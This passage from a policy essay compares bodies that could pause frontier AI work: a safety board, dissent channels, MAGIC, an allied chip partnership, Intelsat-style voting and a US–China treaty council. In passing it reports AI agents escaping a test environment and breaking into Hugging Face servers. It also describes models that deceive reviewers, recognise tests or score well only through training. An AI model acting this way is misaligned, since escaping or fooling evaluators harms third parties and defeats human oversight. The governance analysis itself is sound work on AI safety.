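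Real members' mistakes would be correlated, because they would read the same safety case and rely on the same tests. A model that deceived one member might deceive them all. Suppose one unsafe model in five produces results so convincing that every member votes yes, and that on the other unsafe models each member errs independently 25 percent of the time. Each member is still wrong about 40 percent of unsafe models, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. But requiring seven votes instead of six now lowers the chance of approving an unsafe step only from 22 percent to 20 percent, and requiring all ten would leave it at 20 percent.

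In that situation, a second source of evidence would help more than a stricter voting rule. The board could ask the risk monitoring team to run tests that the developers had not seen, or bring in outsiders with their own methods. Members from different backgrounds might also notice different faults, but only if the evidence contained some sign of them.

### Would current evidence meet the standard?

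Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to what such a board would receive. It assesses misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that existing safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults Anthropic knows about. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

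However, the company's risk reports were originally meant to describe the existing level of risk rather than to argue, as a safety case does, that a system is safe enough (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Such a report can still show how much of a safety case is possible with current methods.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's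 methods would have detected a higher risk.

A safety board might therefore have to refuse a model that it agrees is probably safe, because the team has not proved its case. The board could also accept the narrower argument that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. That argument seems to have been good enough for the models of July 2026, but it weakens as models become more capable. Eventually the team would have to show that a powerful model would not try to cause harm or that the safeguards would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues found those parts of the case the least convincing.

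The trend in 2026 was in that direction. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. It also notes that the company's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and had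 updated the one for automated research since its previous report. Under the proposed design, the board would set the limits, so a project could not relax them when a model came close.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly verify such claims yet. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only show that training has taught a model to do well on the test. She also points out that companies do not usually make standard, structured claims that an outsider could prove wrong. A board could fix this last problem by prescribing the form of the safety case, but that would not supply the missing measurement methods.

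The board would have better access to evidence than METR had for its October review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. On 15 October, after that review, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese-language article by Akinai (2026) for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

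Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Similarly, members of a board inside a secret government project could see everything, but outsiders would have to trust their judgment. More access would not settle every question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

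### Would the board stop everything?

Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the board will probably need to pause the project at some point. She wants it to apply the safety standard strictly, but thinks that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before the project can train one. She would also treat clear evidence that reliable tests cannot be ready in time as a reason to pause.

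A critic could object that this amounts to a ban, leaving the project stuck at a checkpoint while China continued. Congress might never create such a board for a project it was funding to win a race. If it did, it might revoke the board's powers after the first important refusal, as it could have done if the General Advisory Committee had been able to veto the hydrogen bomb.

The board could let some work continue at first, because the standard is an acceptable level of risk rather than no risk. METR's reviews suggest that the board could have approved some uses of the models that existed in July 2026. It could also let a model do safety research but not design its successor. How long the board could keep giving such approvals depends on whether safety methods improve as quickly as the models. If the methods fall behind, the board would approve less and less, as Hastings-Woodhouse intends.

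She acknowledges that this would delay AGI, but argues that the project should accept the delay and prepare for it because losing control of a system more capable than people could be irreversible wherever it happened. A single national project would at least have no American rival to overtake it during a pause. If the board found a credible danger that would take a long time to fix, she would want the United States to tell China that it had stopped development, ideally share evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. A national laboratory would work in advance on ways to verify such a treaty. Another team, separate from the developers, would track China's progress, so that those assessing the threat had no reason to exaggerate it to justify going faster.

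This answers much of the objection if a pause leads to better safety methods or to an agreement with China. If it leads to neither, the United States would eventually lose its lead. The board would have to keep refusing, because a rival's progress does not make a model safer, and the argument would move to the president and Congress. They could still accept the risk by changing the law, but this would be harder because they would have to do it openly, after experts had told them that the project could not show its model was safe.

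Voluntary commitments look weaker still. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as evidence that developers already accept the need for pauses. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has since criticised version 3 for abandoning the company's promise to slow or stop development unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The change supports Hastings-Woodhouse's view that competition weakens such promises, though a company with less cautious rivals may well need flexibility. A law would be harder to change than a company's policy, but members of Congress would feel some of the same pressure.

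### Dissent channels and the OpenAI dismissals

An engineer who sees an immediate danger could stop a run. For less urgent concerns, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel open to contractors as well as government employees. A researcher might use it if they think that a test is too easy, or that managers are ignoring a pattern of small failures.

In some agencies, staff can use dissent channels only to tell leaders that they disagree. She prefers a channel that must lead to a decision, like the NRC's process for differing professional opinions, in which a three-person panel reviews the complaint. Ideally, all the panelists have relevant expertise and none is in the complainant's chain of command. The complainant may appeal. In the AGI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel, and a representative could present the complaint to keep its author anonymous. In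 a small technical team, though, colleagues might easily guess who wrote it.

The law may not protect people who use the channel. According to the government's Office of Special Counsel, nobody has tested whether whistleblower laws cover dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is hard to prove for a risk that experts disagree about. Hastings-Woodhouse supports amending the law to name dissent channels, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

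A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell dissent from a breach of confidence. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, whom later versions of the story named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

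ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the account the three gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

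OpenAI disputed this, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust. The company did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator.

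The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the company's account is correct, because colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did cannot be sure what is allowed. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb similarly discouraged scientific advisers from disagreeing openly when they used Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb against him.

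The proposed dissent channel would have helped only partly. A panel could have heard a safety complaint before anyone contacted an outsider, and a board with its own right to information would have depended less on what employees chose to share. But this dispute was about how staff dealt with an evaluator the company had invited, and a complaints channel does not settle what staff may tell such an evaluator. In a classified government project, an employee who misjudged this could be prosecuted. The law creating the board would therefore need to state what employees may show board members and outside evaluators, and protect employees who follow those rules.

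## One shared project run by several countries: MAGIC, an allied partnership and the Intelsat model

A safety board created by Congress could stop an American project but not a Chinese one. Several proposals try to solve this by giving all frontier AI work to one multinational project and restricting such work everywhere else. The project's governing body could then order a pause without fearing that a rival would overtake it.

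### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis describe the most sweeping version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). States would sign a treaty creating a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and only this facility could develop advanced AI. Each member state would make its cloud-computing companies block any outside training run above a set amount of compute (the suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP). Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would not be affected.

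MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable models. The burden of proof would be on the project, so if it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Since nobody has yet proved a frontier model safe, MAGIC might spend years at the first stage.

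Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project and that every country should be able to join. They would let many countries take part in the moratorium but only a few in the most advanced research. They do not explain who would decide that a model was safe, how the members would vote, or what would happen if they disagreed, and they set aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

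The missing voting rule affects whether governments would agree to join. If each member had one vote, countries without any AI companies could outvote the United States and China, giving both a reason to stay out. If those two each had a veto over new work, either could keep the project stopped for reasons unrelated to safety.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds an emergency halt to the design. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and use a "kill switch" to end a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would also hold regular drills to measure how long this took. Drills could show whether officials can shut systems down, which players in RAND's exercises doubted. MAGIC could build powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had convincing evidence that it could do so safely. Miotti does not explain what would happen if only one of the two groups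 were convinced.

### An allied partnership built on access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a smaller group that would be easier to assemble. The United States would lead a partnership with AI companies and with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would share the cost of training runs that might soon require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres and power supply.

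Chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. After a training run, the partnership would pass the chips on to licensed companies and agencies in the member countries and buy the next generation. The partnership would not ban private frontier training, but a company that stayed out would struggle to get enough of the newest chips to compete. It could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

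Belfield considers giving each member a veto, giving each one vote, and weighting votes by financial contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three, because the members could outvote it or reach a deadlock. The United States would more likely consult its allies and then decide. Allies that disagreed could complain or leave. A threat to leave would be serious if it came from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC are essential to making advanced chips, but much weaker if it came from a country that mainly contributed money.

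The partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster of chips and a larger training run. These decisions would be natural checkpoints, since work at the next scale could not start until the partners had committed the money. Even without a vote, an ally could put pressure on the US government by refusing to pay its share. Between these decisions, the allies would have little formal power to stop anything.

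### How Intelsat counted votes

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave allies real votes without letting them outvote the United States. It was founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network, which achieved full coverage in 1969. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents it as a precedent for sharing a technology with both commercial and strategic value.

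The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone, but it wanted partners, partly because a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War. It negotiated with only a few allies at first, and the governments signed interim agreements within two years of the American law that began the process.

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the treaty, and *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note published by the American Society of International Law, lists the opening shares. Out of 100 votes, the United States had 61, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2 and Japan 2. (Forethought puts the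 American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex has 61.0.)

Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. A proposal therefore needed 73.5 votes, and any group with more than 26.5 could block it. For some of these matters, the required margin fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. A proposal then needed 69.5 votes, and blocking it took more than 30.5.

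| Members voting no | Votes | Could they block at first? | Could they block after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Yes | Yes |
| All of Western Europe | 30.5 | Yes | No |
| Western Europe without Britain | 22.1 | No | No |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | No | No |
| Those three with Canada and Australia | 27.1 | Yes | No |
| Western Europe with Japan | 32.5 | Yes | Yes |

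Western Europe could block a proposal only if Britain, France and West Germany all voted no, because the rest had too few votes if any one of them was missing. After 60 days, the United States could pass the proposal with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, whose combined 8.5 votes exactly met the lower margin then required. If Canada, Australia or Japan sided with Europe, the proposal still failed.

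In an AI project, a rule like this would let a worried minority hold up a training run for two months while investigators examined the evidence. To extend the hold, the minority would have to persuade at least one more member. The rule would work for a suspicion that investigators could settle quickly, but not for a problem that took a year to fix.

Europe could also lose its power to block decisions as new members joined. Newcomers could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion. The United States would still have had a majority, with 50.6 percent (83 percent of its original 61). But the required margin stayed at 12.5 votes, and newcomers could provide some of them. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, Western Europe could no longer block a decision by itself. An AI project that copied this rule would have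 to raise the margin as it grew, or its founding allies would lose their veto.

Intelsat's members decided most matters unanimously, according to Forethought, so the formal votes may have mattered mainly as a threat in negotiations. The members also depended on the United States for information. COMSAT, the American company that cast the country's 61 votes, managed the satellite system, drew up the budgets and recommended which satellites to build. The treaty required COMSAT to give any member the information that member needed to do its job, but a similar arrangement for AI would leave the member with the most votes in control of most of the safety evidence.

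The United States accepted these terms for a limited time. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the system, and COMSAT gave up management over the following years. Forethought suggests that an AI project could likewise start quickly on terms that favoured the United States and renegotiate later. However, the American lead in satellites was expected to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise concessions and more reason to break that promise. Any Intelsat member could also withdraw with three months' notice, a right that would be much more dangerous in an AI project if the departing member took a frontier model with it.

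### Who could pause an "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and would have to prove that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

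The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that respected the training limit, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

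The second condition, that six of the nine founders must agree, could become the allies' only way to block a major decision. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, at most 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the American 52 would be just over two thirds of them. Any four of the other founders could still block a major decision. But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix includes only the two-thirds vote, and under that wording the allies might not be able to block anything.

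A pause is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order or refuse one by itself. A disagreement would keep a finished model from being deployed, but training could continue. The members could partly fix this by writing the conditions that would require a pause into the project's safety policy, which needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

The allies would have more power over the project's equipment than over its votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models so that using them required the consent of six founders. Forethought wants these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they could also enforce a pause. The proposal leaves open whether one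 government could use its switch alone and who could turn the data centres back on. If one government could act alone, any of the nine could order an emergency halt, perhaps as a bargaining tactic in an unrelated dispute.

### Would a single project be easier to pause?

The case for a single project is that competition makes pausing hard. If all frontier work happens in one place, no rival can use a pause to catch up, so the project could pause when several competing ones would be afraid to. One governing body can also stop everything with a single decision, and the project can concentrate its security on one set of models.

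The claim about rivals is fully true only if every country capable of frontier work joins. MAGIC is meant to include them all, but Belfield thinks inviting China into the allied partnership would create too great a risk of espionage. An allied project would remove competition among American companies, and its pooled resources might give it a longer lead over China. It could then pause for longer, though still only for a limited time.

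A merger might not even lengthen the West's lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that China might respond by merging its own projects, and that bureaucracy might slow a merged Western project. Pausing could also become politically harder if leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, since they would find it awkward to stop just when the technology became most dangerous.

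The proposals offer countries outside the project some reassurance. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its own members when a large training run was due and how much compute it would use, so it could share some of that information with China too. The Intelsat-style proposal offers countries that respect the training limit a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. These offers might help, but China would have to trust a project that could soon be too powerful for anyone to make it keep its promises.

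Small projects could also become rivals, because all three designs use compute as a rough measure of capability, and better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's limit over time to compensate. A lower limit would cover more developers, and they concede that a limit based on compute may eventually stop working. MAGIC's suggested limit was already strict. Belfield estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which was released before the proposal appeared, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit.

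The security argument for a single project is stronger. With several projects, a thief needs to get into only one. Suppose each of three projects had an independent 10 percent chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were higher than that.

The risk of theft might be higher with a merged project, because a project with the only frontier models would attract more determined attacks. It could also employ more people than the companies it replaced, any of whom might leak something. Forethought therefore leaves open whether merging would make theft less likely overall. Merging looks more useful against criminals than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive to do so. Governments could get some of the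 same benefit by requiring strict security at every frontier company.

In a single shared project, one body could order a pause more quickly, but one wrong vote could also let all frontier work continue. Competing companies have some reason to examine each other's models and expose mistakes, but within one project, most of the people who understood the technology would work for the organisation they might need to criticise.

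The people voting may also want the project to continue. In the Intelsat-style proposal, the governing board represents countries that invested in the project and share its profits. A country with half the shares would lose half of any profit that a pause delayed. MAGIC would spread its benefits more evenly, but its members would still be waiting for the medicines and economic growth that persuaded them to join. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate risk monitoring team would help, but the member countries would still cast the votes. A shared project may therefore also need a rule that work stops unless the team has approved it.

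The most serious objection is that one project would concentrate too much power. A multinational project could face even fewer rivals able to restrain it than the committee in AI 2027 does. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an openly one-sided essay on these dangers, concedes that a single project could still be the best option.

In a 2024 analysis, Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought doubts that formal checks would restrain a project once it had enormous power. The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, and a reader who thinks it is much higher could accept more concentrated power for a better chance of pausing.

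Forethought's later work is more favourable to a shared project, largely because it compares it with a project run by a single government. *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, control by several democracies would be safer than control by one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The draft treaty's author tentatively prefers an international project even to well-regulated private companies, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

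These positions are compatible. Sharing control among allies makes a single project less dangerous, but it does not show that there should be one. The 2024 analysis also suggests keeping several projects and requiring each to get approval from one central body before training a much more capable model. That body could pause every project at the same checkpoint, so none would fall behind the others, and no single organisation would own all the frontier models. This would provide most of a merger's advantages for pausing, as long as the body had authority over every serious competitor.

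## A treaty council that keeps a halt in force

A body with authority over every serious competitor would have to cover both the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would create one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt. Most of the committees discussed so far would monitor an active project and sometimes stop it. Under this treaty, frontier training would already have stopped, and a council would decide whether to change its terms.

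Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of it causing human extinction would justify a halt. In July 2026 they published their main argument, without the treaty text, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026).

### The limits

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, but smaller runs would not. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download.

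These limits are far below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues limit compute only because capability is hard to predict before training. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because methods may become more efficient.

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. The treaty would therefore require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster would be little use for a banned run. The treaty would also restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes training much more efficient.

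### Who decides

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. Other countries could join the treaty and recommend amendments, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. The council would act only by consensus, so nothing would change if its members disagreed.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing planned training runs, testing models and proposing new limits. Either council member could veto its decisions.

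The council appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body, to a four-year term that can be renewed once. It can also recall the Director-General early. Both decisions require consensus, so one government could block a candidate but could not by itself remove a Director-General whose decisions it disliked. A Director-General who wanted a second term would still have to please both governments. Scher and colleagues do not specify who would take over if the governments could not agree on a successor.

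The Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, whereas an ordinary change by the technical body appears to stand unless a member vetoes it. A careful Director-General would start the ordinary procedure on the same day as the emergency one, so that the change would not lapse simply because the council failed to act.

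An emergency change may not last even the thirty days. The members' veto covers the technical body's decisions in general, and the drafters comment that its rapid decisions must survive that veto, so a member could probably cancel the change on the day it began.

| Decision | Whose agreement it needs | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to a limit | The technical body, with no veto | The old limit stays |
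| Emergency change to a limit | The Director-General, for up to 30 days | It lapses, or a veto ends it sooner |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Order to pause a run under way | The technical body, with no veto | The run can continue |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Both members | No inspection takes place |
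| Recall of the Director-General | Both members | The Director-General stays |
| Amendment to the treaty | Both members | The treaty stays as it is |

### One member wants looser limits

Suppose the United States wants to raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and China refuses. The council cannot act without China's consent. The technical body can raise the threshold or grant exemptions for work such as safety tests or medical AI, but China can veto either decision. The United States also needs China's consent to install a more cooperative Director-General. Its only remaining lawful option is to withdraw from the treaty.

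The halt is well protected against a single government that wants to loosen the limits, but if the United States and China both wanted to, no other country could stop them, however many had joined the treaty. Adding members to the council would make loosening the limits harder, but each new member could also veto tighter ones.

### The technical body wants tighter limits

Suppose someone discovers a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. This is plausible, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The Director-General immediately lowers every training limit to a tenth of its previous level. The United States wants to keep the new limits, but China thinks the danger is exaggerated and refuses.

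Because the council is deadlocked, the limits return to their old values after thirty days at most. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is then legal again, but it can now produce a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP before the discovery, so the limit is effectively ten times looser.

The United States can still limit the damage. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the American inspectors could refuse Chinese runs that used the new method. These runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, and the United States could veto adding the new method to it. A single worried member can therefore achieve much of what the technical body wanted for large declared runs.

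It cannot do the same for small or hidden ones. Nobody has to approve a run below 10^22 FLOP, and nobody monitors a cluster of 16 H100s. With the new method, such a cluster could match an old 10^24 run in about 73 days instead of two years. The run would be illegal, but inspectors might never find it. Restoring the two-year margin would require lowering the permitted cluster size to one or two chips, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than a hundred to be hard to find.

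The veto therefore keeps in place whatever limits the treaty starts with. This favours safety while those limits are strict enough, but becomes dangerous once new methods make them too loose.

The technical body's power to pause a run has a similar weakness. The body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the country doing the training could apparently veto the order. The other country's inspectors must approve a run before it starts, and the treaty does not let them withdraw that approval later. Drafters could fix this by exempting pause orders from the veto, or by making each approval expire after a set amount of compute.

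### The Baruch Plan and the veto on punishment

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock. Much of the plan came from a report that Acheson and Lilienthal had overseen and Oppenheimer had helped to write. Baruch added that punishment for violations must be certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

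The Soviet Union replied within days that countries should ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, and that the veto must stay. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the negotiations failed.

The loss of the veto was only part of the reason for the Soviet refusal. Without it, Soviet leaders could expect to lose any vote on punishment, because most United Nations members at the time sided with the United States. The order of the steps also favoured the Americans, who would keep their bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own bomb project. Truman would not surrender the bomb before the controls were in place, and Stalin was already trying to build one, so he might well have refused even a version that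 kept the veto.

Acheson thought the fight over the veto was a mistake because no voting rule could settle what to do if a great power broke the agreement. The others would still have to decide whether to risk war with it.

Scher and colleagues' treaty is closer to Acheson's view than to Baruch's. The council needs consensus to declare a violation, so an accused member can block the finding. But any country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act without the council. That country should normally start with sanctions, but may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that acted can block any criticism.

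The veto protects a cheating government from a formal verdict but not from attack. Under the treaty, members should not treat a measured attack as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power showing that restraint just after its data centre has been bombed. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act against such a threat with or without a treaty, and that stating the rules openly strengthens deterrence and makes the power to attack harder to misuse. This argument is more convincing for attacks on smaller countries than for an attack by one of the two council members on the other.

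### The atomic energy agency's board

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no such board, so they presumably mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the treaty. Their council is not much like the IAEA's board, which has 35 member countries. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22. Each country has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a few, such as the budget, need two thirds.

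On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against. Under the proposed AI council's rules, a single member's objection would have prevented the finding.

The great powers can accept majority voting at the IAEA more easily because the board seldom judges them. The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to submit their weapons programmes to inspection. The board also cannot punish violations. It can report them to the Security Council, where those five countries each have a veto. But under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the main countries to inspect, and neither is likely to let a majority of other governments rule on its compliance.

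An earlier version by the same team, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more like the IAEA. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member has a veto. If the members cannot reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six countries could keep a tighter limit in force.

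This would solve the deadlock in the example above, but it would also let a majority loosen the limits over American or Chinese objections. Under the tentative draft, a medium-sized training run could go ahead if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days, whereas the November 2025 treaty requires written approval.

### Ending the halt and leaving the treaty

The treaty has no end date and sets no conditions for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some in the report that accompanies it:

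- a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

They expect that meeting such conditions could take decades. The treaty includes none of these conditions, so the council would not have to keep the halt until they were met, or lift it once they were. The technical body could raise the limits step by step if neither member objected, but repealing the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment.

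The drafters argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because they could always shorten it later, but shortening it requires both council members to agree. A government that found the halt useful for other reasons, such as holding back its rival's economy, could keep it in force indefinitely. Precise conditions for ending the halt would be hard to write today, but the treaty could at least require the technical body to report on progress towards them at the review conferences held every three years.

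A country may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it leaves, other countries may attack any project there that aims at superintelligence.

These terms are much harsher than those of the NPT, which North Korea left before testing a bomb in 2006, and they may be too harsh to work. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to give notice and surrender the chips it needed, so it would probably expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the treaty.

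### How long compute limits could work

In 2025 the drafters believed their proposal would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but they warned that new capabilities or methods could weaken it. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, after three years a training run at the 10^24 limit could reach a capability that originally required about 27 times as much compute.

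This is why they would restrict research as well as training, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking that researchers comply. Even good checks might miss a few people working on an approach that needs little hardware.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute level at which a control stops working. As the compute needed for dangerous training falls, more people can afford it and each control moves closer to its breaking point.

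A halt may also become less stable as countries acquire more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that have agreed to stop. With more compute, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

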